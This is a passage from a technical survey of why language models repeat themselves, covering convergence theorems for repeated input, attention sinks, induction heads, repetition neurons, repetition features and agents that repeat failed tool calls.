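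The first digit may have an advantage because its information can take more routes to the last position. In each layer, information can only stay at its position or move to a later one. With five tokens and three layers, there are 15 routes from the first token to the last position, but only one from the last token to itself. Barbero and colleagues derived an upper limit on how strongly each token can affect the final representation by adding up the contributions of all such routes. An instruction at the start of the context therefore has an advantage that may partly offset dilution. However, an upper limit does not guarantee that any information arrives, and the derivation treats the attention weights as if they did not depend on the input.

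A sequence can also collapse towards one that the model has learned. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved that this happens to any sequence within a basin of attraction around the learned one. Their proof covers all transformers whose position encodings stay within a closed and bounded set of values. If a model has learned to continue a long run of `apple`, the same run with one `apples` in it could collapse towards the unbroken run.

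### The limit for a single repeated token

Yona and colleagues proved that the representation converges as a single token is repeated endlessly, and they identified the limit. Convergence is not guaranteed just because each extra copy changes the representation less than the one before. For example, the difference between $\log n$ and $\log(n+1)$ shrinks as $n$ grows, yet $\log n$ grows without bound.

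Let $S_n$ be a fixed prefix of $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of a token, and let $S^*$ be that token alone. As $n$ grows, the representation of the last token in $S_n$ converges to the token's representation in $S^*$. For example, after enough copies of "poem", the model represents the last one almost as if it were the entire context.

The proof for one layer is short. Let $v$ be the value vector of the repeated token, $v_j$ the value vector of prefix token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ that token's attention weight. All the copies have the same value vector, so the attention output at the last position is

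$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j v_j+\Bigl(1-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\Bigr)v .$$

For the token alone, the output is just $v$. The two differ by $\sum_j\alpha_j(v_j-v)$. Each $\alpha_j$ is at most $e^{\delta}/n$, by the result from Veličković and colleagues. If no value vector is longer than $r$, the difference is therefore at most

$$\frac{2rk\,e^{\delta}}{n}.$$

Doubling the number of copies halves this bound. The rest of the layer can enlarge the difference only by a fixed factor, so the difference still shrinks to zero, and the result extends by induction to any number of layers. The position encoding doesn't matter in the first layer as long as it affects only the attention weights, because every weighted average of identical vectors is the same.

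The bound is loose. Two vectors no longer than $r$ can never be more than $2r$ apart, so with ten prefix tokens and $\delta=5.7$, the bound is uninformative until there are about 3,000 copies. Convergence can be visible much earlier. When Yona and colleagues gave Llama 2 a prefix followed by 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla", the output of the first attention layer clearly converged toward its output for the word alone. This check covered only that layer, not the model's final predictions, but they argue that the convergence explains repeated-token divergence, because copies that resemble the first token of a text trigger the circuit that creates attention sinks.

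### Rotary position encoding

Most repetitive prompts repeat whole sentences, usually followed by other text. The tokens in a sentence have different value vectors, so the output of attention now depends on how it weights each token, and those weights depend partly on position.

Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, splits every query and key vector into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. For a token at position $p$, it rotates pair $i$ by the angle $\omega_i p$, where $\omega_i$ is a fixed frequency:

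$$(a,b)\;\to\;(a\cos\omega_i p-b\sin\omega_i p,\;\;a\sin\omega_i p+b\cos\omega_i p).$$

The dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key depends only on the difference between their angles, and so on the distance between the two tokens. If a query and a key both have the pair $(1,0)$ before rotation, that pair contributes $\cos(\omega_i\Delta)$ to the score at distance $\Delta$. Positions 10 and 5 give the same result as positions 1,010 and 1,005. Adding up all the pairs gives

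$$s(\Delta)=\sum_i\bigl(a_i\cos\omega_i\Delta+b_i\sin\omega_i\Delta\bigr),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend on the content of the two tokens.

The score is thus a sum of waves, which rises and falls with distance but never settles at one value. Barbero and colleagues' assumption that positional information fades to zero does not strictly hold for such scores, so proving a theorem about rotary models requires a different argument.

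### The limit for a repeated block

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) presented a theory of endlessly repeated input in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*. Their prompts consist of a prefix, $N$ copies of a block of text, and a suffix. In one example, the prefix asks which of four things poison would harm and lists the options, the block is "A. a Tree is true.", and the suffix is "Answer:". They tracked the representation of the last suffix token, from which the model predicts its answer, as $N$ increased.

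The proof begins with a single head in the first layer. For each token in the block, the score $s$ is a sum of waves in the distance $\Delta$, but attention uses its exponential, $e^s=1+s+s^2/2+\dots$. Multiplying waves gives more waves, so each power of $s$ is also a sum of waves. Since the scores are bounded, a finite sum of waves can approximate $e^s$ to any accuracy at every distance.

The next step is to average over the copies. If the block has $T$ tokens, successive copies of the same token are $T$ positions apart. The average of a wave sampled at equal intervals converges to zero because its peaks and troughs cancel, unless the wave completes a whole number of cycles between samples, in which case every sample is the same and the average stays at that value. For example, if the score is $\cos(\omega\Delta)$, the exponential for a single copy lies between 0.37 and 2.72, but the average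 over many copies normally converges to about 1.27.

Let $\mu_j$ be this long-run average for token $j$ of the block, and $v_j$ its value vector. The prefix and suffix contain a fixed number of tokens, so their combined share of the attention goes to zero. The head's output approaches

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mu_j v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mu_j},$$

a weighted average over the block alone. If the block is a single token, this is just $v$, as in Yona and colleagues' proof. The layer then combines its heads and applies normalisation and a feed-forward network. These operations are continuous, so the suffix token's representation after the first layer also has a limit.

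The second layer is harder because the copies are no longer identical when they reach it. The first copy has only the prefix before it, while the thousandth also has 999 other copies. But the same averaging argument applies to tokens inside the repeated region, so for any tolerance, all copies after some point agree within that tolerance. The finite number of earlier copies receives a vanishing share of attention as $N$ grows. Hu and colleagues replace the late copies with identical ones, show that the resulting error is small, and reuse the argument from the first layer. Yona and colleagues skip this problem in their published induction by treating each layer's output at the last position as if it depended only on the input at that position.

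Repeating this step for every layer shows that the final representation has a limit, and so do the probabilities of the next token. The proof needs the following assumptions:

- The model is causal and runs without randomness.
- Rotary encoding with fixed frequencies is its only source of positional information, apart from the causal mask.
- Its weight matrices are finite, and its internal representations stay within a fixed bound.
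- Its normalisation and feed-forward layers are continuous and can enlarge small differences only by a limited factor.
- Its context window is infinite.

No real model meets the last condition. The theorem also does not cover models that change their rotary frequencies as the context grows. Hu and colleagues emphasise that predictions do not drift without bound, but the third condition already assumes bounded representations. They prove that these bounded representations converge. The theorem does not specify how many copies this takes.

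The result fits the self-reinforcement curves that Xu and colleagues measured, which rose with the first copies of a sentence and then levelled off. In the Bayesian account of many examples, every new example adds evidence for a pattern, but Hu and colleagues conclude that repeating a claim does not keep adding evidence.

### Tests on six small models

Hu and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,769 multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA, 370 open questions from Mintaka and 191 from SimpleQA. The repeated block asserted an answer other than the model's own. The team subtracted the score of the model's original answer from that of the asserted one, so a positive difference means that the model favors the asserted answer.

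Each layer contributes to this difference. The team counted a layer as settled when the remaining variation in its contribution was small compared with the total shift from repetition. The table gives the share of layers that had settled at 1,000 copies, with a tolerance of 0.01. In each cell, the first figure is for attention and the second is for the feed-forward part.

| Model | OpenBookQA | Mintaka | SimpleQA |
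|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 82% / 81% | 79% / 81% | 85% / 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% / 91% | 66% / 69% | 73% / 73% |
| Apollo-1-4B | 80% / 79% | 87% / 91% | 93% / 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% / 84% | 87% / 90% | 93% / 94% |
| Falcon3-3B | 87% / 88% | 93% / 94% | 95% / 94% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48% / 34% | 74% / 69% | 76% / 69% |

With a tolerance of 0.1, every figure was at least 87 per cent. Most layers had therefore nearly stopped changing, although more than half of Qwen2.5-1.5B's layers were still changing noticeably on OpenBookQA. The models' next-token probabilities also stabilised as the number of copies grew.

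Some answers flipped to the asserted answer almost at once, some only after many copies, and some never. In other cases, repetition had an early effect that soon stopped growing. Hu and colleagues illustrate these patterns with individual questions and do not report how common each one is.

A simple model with one head shows how a single rule can produce all of them. Suppose the prefix favours the original answer by 3, the repeated token contributes $b$ towards the asserted answer, and the prefix has as much weight as $W$ copies. The difference between the two answers' scores after $N$ copies is

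$$g(N)=\frac{-3W+bN}{W+N}.$$

With $b=1$ and $W=10$, the answer flips after 30 copies. With $W=1{,}478$, the weight of the 200 instruction tokens in the dilution example, flipping it takes about 4,400 copies. With $b=-1$, the difference rises from $-3$ towards $-1$, so the copies weaken the original answer but never overturn it.

Hu and colleagues also estimated the limit from a model's internal representations and used its sign to predict whether the answer would flip. At 1,000 copies, the predictions were right for an average of 80 per cent of possible changes from a correct answer to a wrong one, 82 per cent from wrong to correct, and 86 per cent from one wrong answer to another. The estimate uses representations from a run with the same number of copies, so it does not forecast the effect of 1,000 copies from a shorter prompt.

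The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B were also erratic. For changes from wrong to correct answers, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed changes and false alarms, was 22 per cent at 500 copies, 20 per cent at 750 and 99 per cent at 1,000.

### What happens to the question

Hu and colleagues call the limit "query-dependent", meaning it varies with the question. But their proof relies on the prefix losing all its attention weight, and their prompts put the question in the prefix, with only "Answer:" in the suffix.

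The proof implies that the limit depends on the block and the final suffix token, but not on the question. The final token still matters because its own representation stays in the residual stream, but the other suffix tokens lose their weight just as the prefix does. Moving the question to the end of the prompt would therefore not preserve its influence in the limit, although it could help at realistic lengths.

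For yes-or-no questions, this means that if the block is `"No" is true.` for two different questions, the model's probabilities after "Answer:" must approach the same values for both. The question can still affect the result indirectly, because it determines which answer the block asserts and which original answer Hu and colleagues compare with the asserted one.

At 1,000 copies, the model has not reached the limit. The question still has some weight, so an estimate of the limit made at that length includes the prefix's contribution. If the answer is still correct at 1,000 copies, this is probably because some heads can still pick out the question, as the wide spread of scores in the Gemma models would allow. That is good evidence of stability over the lengths tested, but the answer might not stay correct for any number of copies, because the theorem proves that a limit exists without showing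 which answer the model gives there.

### Outputs that no longer depend on the other text

A long run of copies may also determine the output, whatever else the context contains. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) defines a model as "overwhelmed" by a string if its next token stays the same no matter what other text, up to a given length, appears alongside that string.

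The method compares the gap between the scores of the two most probable next tokens with the furthest that any score could move if the other text changed. If that movement is less than half the gap, the most probable token cannot change. For example, if the top two scores are 5 and 3, the top token stays ahead as long as neither score can move by as much as 1.

Stambler and colleagues proved that as a context grows by repeating one token, the model tends towards a fixed output, provided that the other text's share of the context shrinks towards zero. The other text can be a passage of 1,000 tokens, for example, but not one that always takes up 1 per cent of the context. The theorem covers transformers with one layer, no position encoding and no causal mask. The context must also end with the repeated token, and one next token must be clearly more probable than any other when the input contains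 only the repeated token.

They also obtained guarantees at finite lengths, for a one-layer model with rotary encoding they had trained on news articles. They repeated the phrase "what is it", added words from *Hamlet* and ended the input with a question mark. At some lengths, with no more than about 500 tokens of repeated text, they used their algorithm to prove that the next token would be the same for every possible order of the *Hamlet* words. This is weaker than showing that the model ignores the words, because only their order varied. The same approach works in principle for deeper models, but the bounds become too loose to be useful.

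### A stable answer can be wrong

None of these theorems addresses whether an output is correct. In Hu and colleagues' tests, some models began with the correct answer and switched to a wrong one as the number of copies grew. Once the probabilities have settled on the wrong answer, adding more copies will not restore the correct one. In the limit, the output no longer depends on the question, so it could be correct only if the repeated block happened to point to the correct answer.

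Convergence does not rule out loops, because the model can repeat itself for a long time if the probability of another copy settles close to 1.

An agent's log usually doesn't meet the theorems' conditions, because a timestamp, a line number or a new error message makes each copy slightly different. The four failed calls in the calendar example are identical, but four copies are far too few for a limit theorem to give a useful prediction. Whether the agent makes the same call a fifth time depends on how strongly its attention heads respond to those copies, which only measurements inside the model can show.

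## Studies of what happens inside the model

Researchers study the inside of a model by recording its activations, the numbers its parts produce as it reads a text, or by changing those numbers and observing the effect on the output. The usual change is ablation, which sets a part's output to zero. Recordings show which parts respond to repeated text, but researchers have to change the activations to show that a part helps cause the model to repeat itself.

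### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, came across attention sinks while trying to make chatbots run indefinitely. A model stores the key and value of every token it reads, so its memory use keeps growing. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B kept only the latest 1,024, its perplexity on a 65,000-token book was 5,158, which means it typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 0.02 per cent. Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered perplexity to 5.40, or a probability of about 19 per cent.

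The opening words of a long text do little to help predict words near its end. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered rather than their meaning. In Llama-2-7B, attention heads in every layer after the first two put a large share of their attention on the first token.

Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant. The leftover attention goes to the first token because every later token can attend to it. Deleting the first token increases all the other weights. If it had 90 per cent of a head's attention, the remaining weights grow tenfold.

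While the sink is in place, attention to it has little effect. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token has an unusually small value vector, so it adds little to a head's output. Its key is also small, but its attention score stays high because the key's direction matches the queries of later tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models benefit from this. Attention mixes information between tokens in every layer, and too much mixing would blur the differences between them, so a head that attends mostly to the sink helps by mixing in very little.

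Attention sinks occur alongside extremely large activations in the residual stream. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they occurred in two dimensions, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depended on the text, and attention concentrated on the tokens that had them.

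These activations arise in an early feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a single number in that network's input controls the activations. When that number moves far enough in one direction, the network produces a massive activation. This would explain how a small difference between two tokens can make only one of them a sink.

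Models differ in which token has massive activations. *House of Cards* (2024) describes a text in which Mistral-7B had them on the first full stop, not the first word. When the text began with the special start-of-sequence marker, they appeared on the marker instead.

### Why a long run of one token resembles the start of a text

LLaMA-2 has no direct signal for absolute position, because rotary encoding conveys only distances between tokens. Yona and colleagues worked out how it still identifies the first token. Heads in its first attention layer attend more strongly to tokens that differ from the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so the layer's output there is unlike its output anywhere else. A single neuron in the next feed-forward network can use this difference to separate first tokens from later ones perfectly. One layer later, a couple of neurons respond to the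 difference by adding very large values to the first token's vector, and later layers then attend to that token.

What the first layer detects is a token that can see only itself. A long run of copies comes close to meeting that description. Suppose a head scores every different token 5 higher than a copy of the current one, and a run of copies follows 11 other tokens. The copies' combined share of attention is

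$$\frac{n}{n+11e^5},$$

which is 6 per cent for 100 copies, 38 per cent for 1,000 and 86 per cent for 10,000. As this share grows, the layer's output approaches its output for the token alone, as the convergence theorem predicts. The copies then receive the mark by mistake, and the neurons enlarge their vectors too.

Three kinds of measurement in LLaMA-2 support this account. In several layers, repeated copies of "the" attracted about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. The length of a repeated token's vector grew with the number of copies until it was close to that of the start marker. Finally, Yona and colleagues shortlisted neurons by how much they added to the start marker's vector, then kept those whose removal shortened the vectors of repeated tokens. Setting these neurons to zero during runs of 1,200 repeats made the vectors of both the copies and the start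 marker much shorter. The team chose the neurons partly for their effect on repeated tokens, but the result still shows that the same neurons enlarge both kinds of vector.

The team found similar neurons in other models. Repeated tokens turned into sinks after about 450 copies in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama-3-8B. However, the first attention layer behaved as described only in LLaMA-2, so the other models must mark the first token in some other way. Even in LLaMA-2, some words, such as "dust", never became sinks no matter how many times they were repeated.

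The last step, from false sinks to unrelated text, has less support. When many tokens attract the attention that normally goes to one, a disturbance is likely, but this doesn't explain why the output becomes a new, fluent passage. Divergence of this kind has sometimes exposed text from a model's training data, and Yona and colleagues say they don't know how the sinks lead to that.

#### The patch

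If false sinks cause the divergence, preventing them should stop it. Yona and colleagues wrote a patch that records one sink neuron's output at the prompt's second token, which is not normally a sink, and uses that value at every later position. The first token keeps its large vector, but no other token can get one through that neuron. The team gives examples of the patch's effect on repeated prompts but no success rate.

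They did measure side effects, using five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | AI2-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | +0.12 | −0.02 | −1.83 | 0.00 | +0.26 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | +0.97 | +0.01 | +0.24 | +0.08 | −0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.83 | −0.48 | −1.11 | −0.48 | −0.51 |

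Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which is fair for LLaMA-2. But Mistral scored lower on all five tests, by 0.7 points on average, so the patch may slightly impair that model. The tests also use ordinary questions, so they would not reveal harm in texts where a later token, such as a full stop in Sun and colleagues' study, needs a large vector.

#### Models that do not need a sink

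Some designs give a head another way to avoid paying attention. Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters. One was standard, another began every training text with a learned token meant to serve as the sink, and the remaining one used a modified softmax:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The extra 1 allows all the weights to be small at once. With one opening token and the latest 1,023 in memory, perplexity was 18.01 for the model with the learned token, 18.49 for the standard model and 19.90 for the model with the modified softmax. A single dedicated token was therefore enough, while the standard model needed at least two opening tokens to come close to 18.01.

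A dedicated token alone may not prevent false sinks. LLaMA-2 has a start marker, and repeated tokens still acquired large vectors. But its training did not consistently place the marker at the start of the text, so a model trained with a true sink token might behave differently.

The modified softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator, addresses the problem more directly. If every score is 0, a lone token has a weight of 1/2, while 1,000 copies have a combined weight of 1,000/1,001. With the ordinary softmax, the total is 1 in both cases, which is why the first layer confuses them. The extra 1 could let the model tell a lone token from a long run, although the difference shrinks when the scores are high. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity on a book, so their figures do not show whether a model would use this difference.

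Another approach, gated attention, multiplies a head's output by a learned gate value that can be close to zero, so the head can be effectively turned off when it has nothing to contribute. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cites a paper whose title describes its gated design as "attention-sink-free". Long runs of one word would be a useful test for such a model. If Yona and colleagues are right, false sinks should not make it diverge, though it could still miscount the copies.

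### Heads that copy what came next

A repeated sentence contains different tokens, so the heads in LLaMA-2's first layer can always attend to other tokens. The false mark is therefore unlikely to explain loops of whole sentences. Induction heads are a more likely explanation, because they match the current text to an earlier copy and predict what followed it.

Induction heads work together with heads in earlier layers. Suppose the context contains "Budget review" and the model has just written "Budget" again. When the model first processed the phrase, an earlier head added to the residual stream of "review" the information that the previous token was "Budget". The induction head attends to "review" because it carries this information, and raises the probability that "review" comes next. Once the model has written "review", the same process can supply the word after it, and so on to the end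 of the sentence.

When a context contains several copies of a phrase, an induction head can attend to more than one of them. Saanum (2025) repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and recorded the attention of induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended most to the most recent copy, while another spread its attention about equally over all of them. The number of copies may therefore affect some heads much more than others.

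Models copy less accurately when their training gives them no incentive to copy. In a test reported in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, models trained this way had to complete the second copy of a sequence of random tokens, which is possible only by looking at the first. Their accuracy was 66 per cent lower than that of a normally trained model, and 89 per cent lower in a stricter version. They also did worse on most tasks that require finding an answer in the context.

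Removing heads from a trained model leads to a similar conclusion. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) identified induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B by giving it four copies of a random 50-token sequence and measuring how strongly each head attended to the matching place in earlier copies. Ablating the top 3 per cent, or 31 of 1,024 heads, sharply reduced the number of looping outputs. But ablating larger shares brought some of the repetition back, and ablating random heads also reduced loops to some extent, so heads outside this small group evidently contribute too.

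Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, made the stronger claim that induction heads cause loops by dominating the output and preventing other heads from contributing to it. Wang withdrew the paper in December 2025, so it should not count as evidence.

### Two ways to produce the same loop

If all loops came from induction heads, the same heads should be active whenever a model writes a given loop. Mahaut and Franzon (2025) tested this in *Repetitions are not all alike* by making models write identical loops for different reasons. Pythia-1.4B continued the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences with greedy decoding, and fell into a loop in 82 per cent of cases. These looping cases served as "natural" prompts. For each one, the researchers also made a copying prompt containing only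 two copies of the looping text. The model continued both prompts with the same words.

After a natural prompt, the model gave the looping text a high probability from the start. With the copying prompt, the probability started much lower and rose steeply around the second copy. After several copies, the two probabilities were close.

Mahaut and Franzon measured what each attention head contributed by translating its output into scores for possible next tokens. They then compared the score of the token that would continue the loop with that of the most likely token that would break it. Two heads gave the loop-continuing token the higher score after both kinds of prompt, but after natural prompts the difference peaked only when the loop had already repeated. This suggests that natural loops begin without the copying heads, which start to contribute once there is text to copy.

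With copying prompts, a few of the remaining heads pushed the output strongly toward the loop, most had little effect, and some increasingly pushed it toward a token that would break the loop. After natural prompts, nearly all of them pushed the output toward the loop at least slightly, and none clearly pushed it away. Natural loops thus depended on weak contributions from across the model rather than on the small, dedicated set of heads used for copying.

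Random sampling also affected the two kinds of loops differently. The researchers used top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a limit $p$. When the copying prompt contained several copies, the model usually reproduced the same loop even at high values of $p$. With natural prompts, it often still repeated itself, but the repeated text changed. For example, after a line advertising a film download, the model repeated text about one film under greedy decoding and about another when sampling with $p=0.2$.

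The November 2025 version of the paper compares the two kinds of repetition during training. The heads used for prompted copying gradually specialised. Natural loops appeared early in training and had no well-defined circuit. During these loops, the model attended disproportionately to tokens that carry little information, which fits the idea that repetition is a fallback when the model has no better continuation.

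These results are correlations, because Mahaut and Franzon did not switch any heads off. Their two prompts also differ in content as well as in the reason for the loop, since one contains varied text and the other contains only repeated text. The contrast was much weaker in Pythia-70M, which relied on the same two heads in both cases. It was about as strong in Pythia-6.9B as in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but the researchers had to run Pythia-6.9B at reduced numerical precision.

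### Neurons that respond to repetition

Feed-forward networks contain far more units than there are attention heads, so they might allow finer control. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with 1.8 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron $n$, they averaged its activation over the 30 tokens before the loop began and the 30 tokens after, and calculated the difference:

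$$\Delta_n=\bar a_n^{\,\text{after}}-\bar a_n^{\,\text{before}}.$$

Only a few neurons had a large difference. The strongest became steadily more active as the repetition continued, which is consistent with the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured in a model's output. The last layer contained more of these "repetition neurons" than any other, and the middle of the network contained a smaller cluster.

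Hiraoka and Inui tested whether repetition neurons cause loops by setting their activations to zero at the point where each of 100 new texts had begun to repeat. This prevented up to 25 per cent of the loops, or 35 per cent with the best settings, which was more than switching off random neurons did. It hardly reduced the models' general ability to predict text. The researchers estimate that repetition neurons account for roughly 30 per cent of the problem and do not identify what causes the rest.

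The researchers also tried the reverse, adding 1 to the neurons' activations while a model was writing text that would not otherwise have looped, and more texts became repetitive. In one example, Gemma-2B was describing a kitchen sink drain. It finished its current sentence normally, then began to copy sentences it had written before the intervention. The neurons seem to encourage copying from the context, not just choosing common phrases. But activating random neurons also caused many loops, so less specific disturbances can cause repetition too.

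#### The cost of switching them off

Doan and colleagues tested which other abilities a model loses without these neurons. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to label another. In one task, strings such as "XHXH" had the label "Foo" and strings without a pattern had the label "Bar". In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal, so the model had to recognise a relation between meanings. Across five tasks, the team measured recall, the share of patterned items that the model labelled correctly.

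Ablating 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the network lowered recall by 38 to 68 percentage points. Ablating the top 3 per cent of induction heads lowered it by 53 to 77 points. Ablating both the neurons and the heads lowered recall by more than 90 per cent on three of the tasks, while ablating equal numbers of random neurons and heads had almost no effect.

Part of this loss may reflect a general shift toward answering "Bar". Such a shift would also improve recall for patternless items, which usually did rise after the same interventions. But on the "XHXH" task, ablating the heads lowered recall for patterned strings by 77 points and raised it for patternless strings by only 14, so the shift is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

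Ablating the neurons in the middle of the network did less harm. Ablating 250 of them still reduced looping and lowered recall by no more than 7 points. In translation into English without examples, ablating the late neurons lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, by 6 to 12 points, depending on the language, while ablating the middle ones never lowered it by more than 1.

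Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which push the model to repeat it. They base this on the large loss from removing both. That loss would also be likely if the heads and neurons acted separately and each could partly make up for the other. Hiraoka and Inui's earlier recordings give mixed evidence, because the heads and neurons clustered in similar layers in Gemma-2B but not in the Pythia and LLaMA models. Recording the neurons while switching off only the heads would test the proposal more directly.

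### Features linked to repetition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these by describing an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few "features", each with its own direction:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength, which is zero for most features in any given text. Adding more of $w_i$ to the model's activations strengthens feature $i$.

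Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used this method on three models. They looked for the layers that contributed most to predicting another "Jack" after "He hit Jack Jack Jack". These were in the middle and at the end of the network, which roughly matches where Hiraoka and Inui found repetition neurons. Yao and colleagues then strengthened the features in those layers one at a time and kept the ones that made the model's answers repetitive.

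The table shows average repetition scores for questions that ask for a list, with all the selected features in one layer turned up or down. As a control, the team turned up the same number of other features.

| Model and layer | Unchanged | Other features up | Repetition features up | Repetition features down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
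| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The increase is unsurprising because the team had selected the features for having this effect. The decrease is a better test, and it was substantial in two of the three models. The decrease was much smaller for ordinary questions, whose answers already contained little repetition. In the same layer of Llama, for example, the score fell only from 0.19 to 0.17.

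The score also measures something broader than looping. It is the weighted share of words that occur more than once:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{i:\,f_i>1} f_i^{\,w}}{\sum_i f_i^{\,w}},$$

where $f_i$ now stands for the number of times word $i$ appears and $w$ is a weight. With $w=1$, "the cat saw the dog" scores 0.4, because two of its five words are "the". That is exactly the threshold at which Yao and colleagues counted a feature as a repetition feature, though they chose it after asking people to judge the texts.

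The features that appeared in more than one set of questions mostly concerned names, time and mathematics. Some of them may represent a subject that the model gets stuck on when the feature is too strong, rather than repetition itself. Similarly, turning up a control feature about political campaigns made the model keep mentioning a president. The study shows that certain directions in a model's activations can produce or reduce repetition, but not that natural loops start there.

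### From one token to a whole turn

The experiments suggest different explanations for different failures. The sink circuit can explain why a model breaks off a run of one repeated token and writes unrelated text. It does not explain well why a model writes thousands of extra copies, because in that case the model continues the pattern. That failure fits the difficulty tracking position that Guo's and Wen's teams found in copying tests.

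When a sentence repeats, induction heads and repetition neurons explain why the loop is hard to leave. They explain less well how it starts, because in the natural loops that Mahaut and Franzon studied, the copying heads became fully active only after the first repetition. The errors in learning that Pipis and colleagues studied could explain the start, by leading a model to write a passage twice and so giving the copying heads text to match.

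A repeated agent turn, made up of an action and its result, can run to hundreds of tokens, much longer than the repeats in the internal studies. The loops in Mahaut and Franzon's work were typically about 25 tokens long, and Hiraoka and Inui looked for repeated sequences of ten tokens. An induction head could still copy a longer repeat, because it has to match only the latest few tokens at each step. In the calendar example, `create_event(` is enough for it to find the four earlier calls, and each further token that the model copies makes the next match easier. This fits Gumaan's finding that most of the rise in the probability of repeating a failed call comes from the presence of the call's text.

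Copying text explains self-conditioning less easily, because the wrong totals in Sinha and colleagues' running sum were mostly different numbers. The model would have to pick up the more general pattern that the answers are wrong. Doan and colleagues showed that induction heads can help recognise patterns whose words don't repeat, such as a fruit followed by an animal. It is not known whether these heads also respond to a history of mistakes.

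These explanations come mostly from small open models. The experiments that removed heads, neurons or features to reduce repetition used models with at most 13 billion parameters, many of which had no training to follow instructions or use tools. Such training could greatly affect how a model responds to a repeated turn. An agent that has learned to respond to error messages may give "invalid date" enough weight to overcome the copying heads, even with four identical calls in its context.

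## Experiments on agents that repeat their own actions

Each action an agent takes and its result become part of the context for the next action. After ten steps, the context contains ten actions in the same format, each paired with a result. This looks much like a prompt that teaches a task by example, except that the actions are whatever the model happened to do, rather than examples a person chose because they were correct.

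Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that models imitate their own past actions as if these were a set of examples, a tendency they call conversational inertia. According to *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), models in long conversations stick to their earlier reasoning about as strongly whether it was good or bad.

Exact repeats are common in some agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model called the same tool with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 12.4 per cent of its runs. According to *DeLoop* (2026), the agent software OpenHands treats an agent as stuck when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. The agent in the calendar example has reached this threshold.

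Some loops come from the harness rather than the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and found 68 failures in which a program could keep calling a model or tool without a firm limit, for instance by requesting new plans until it could read one. A cap on retries stops both this kind of loop and a model that keeps choosing the same action, but it doesn't explain why the model repeats the action.

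### Whether a recorded failure discourages the same call

An error message ought to make a model less likely to repeat the call that caused it. Gumaan tested this by comparing the probability of a failed call before and after the harness records the failure. For a context $C$, a failed call $a$ and its error message $o$, the "corrective gain" is

$$G=\log p(a\mid C)-\log p(a\mid C\oplus(a,o)).$$

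A positive $G$ means that the record discouraged the call, and a negative $G$ means that the call became more likely.

The main test used six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan gave every model the same failures by adding typical mistakes to correct tool calls, such as a missing argument or a date written in words.

The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4. Spread over the tokens of a call, that makes each token about 2.8 times as probable. When Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6 to 54 per cent. Greedy decoding would never have produced the failed call before the failure, but would have reproduced it exactly in 19 per cent of cases afterwards. That rate ranged from 43 per cent for the smallest model to zero for two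 of the others.

The correct call also became more probable, because it shares most of its text with the failed call, but its probability rose much less. Three of the models also had negative gains when repairing short Python programs, and the effect per token was about the same size.

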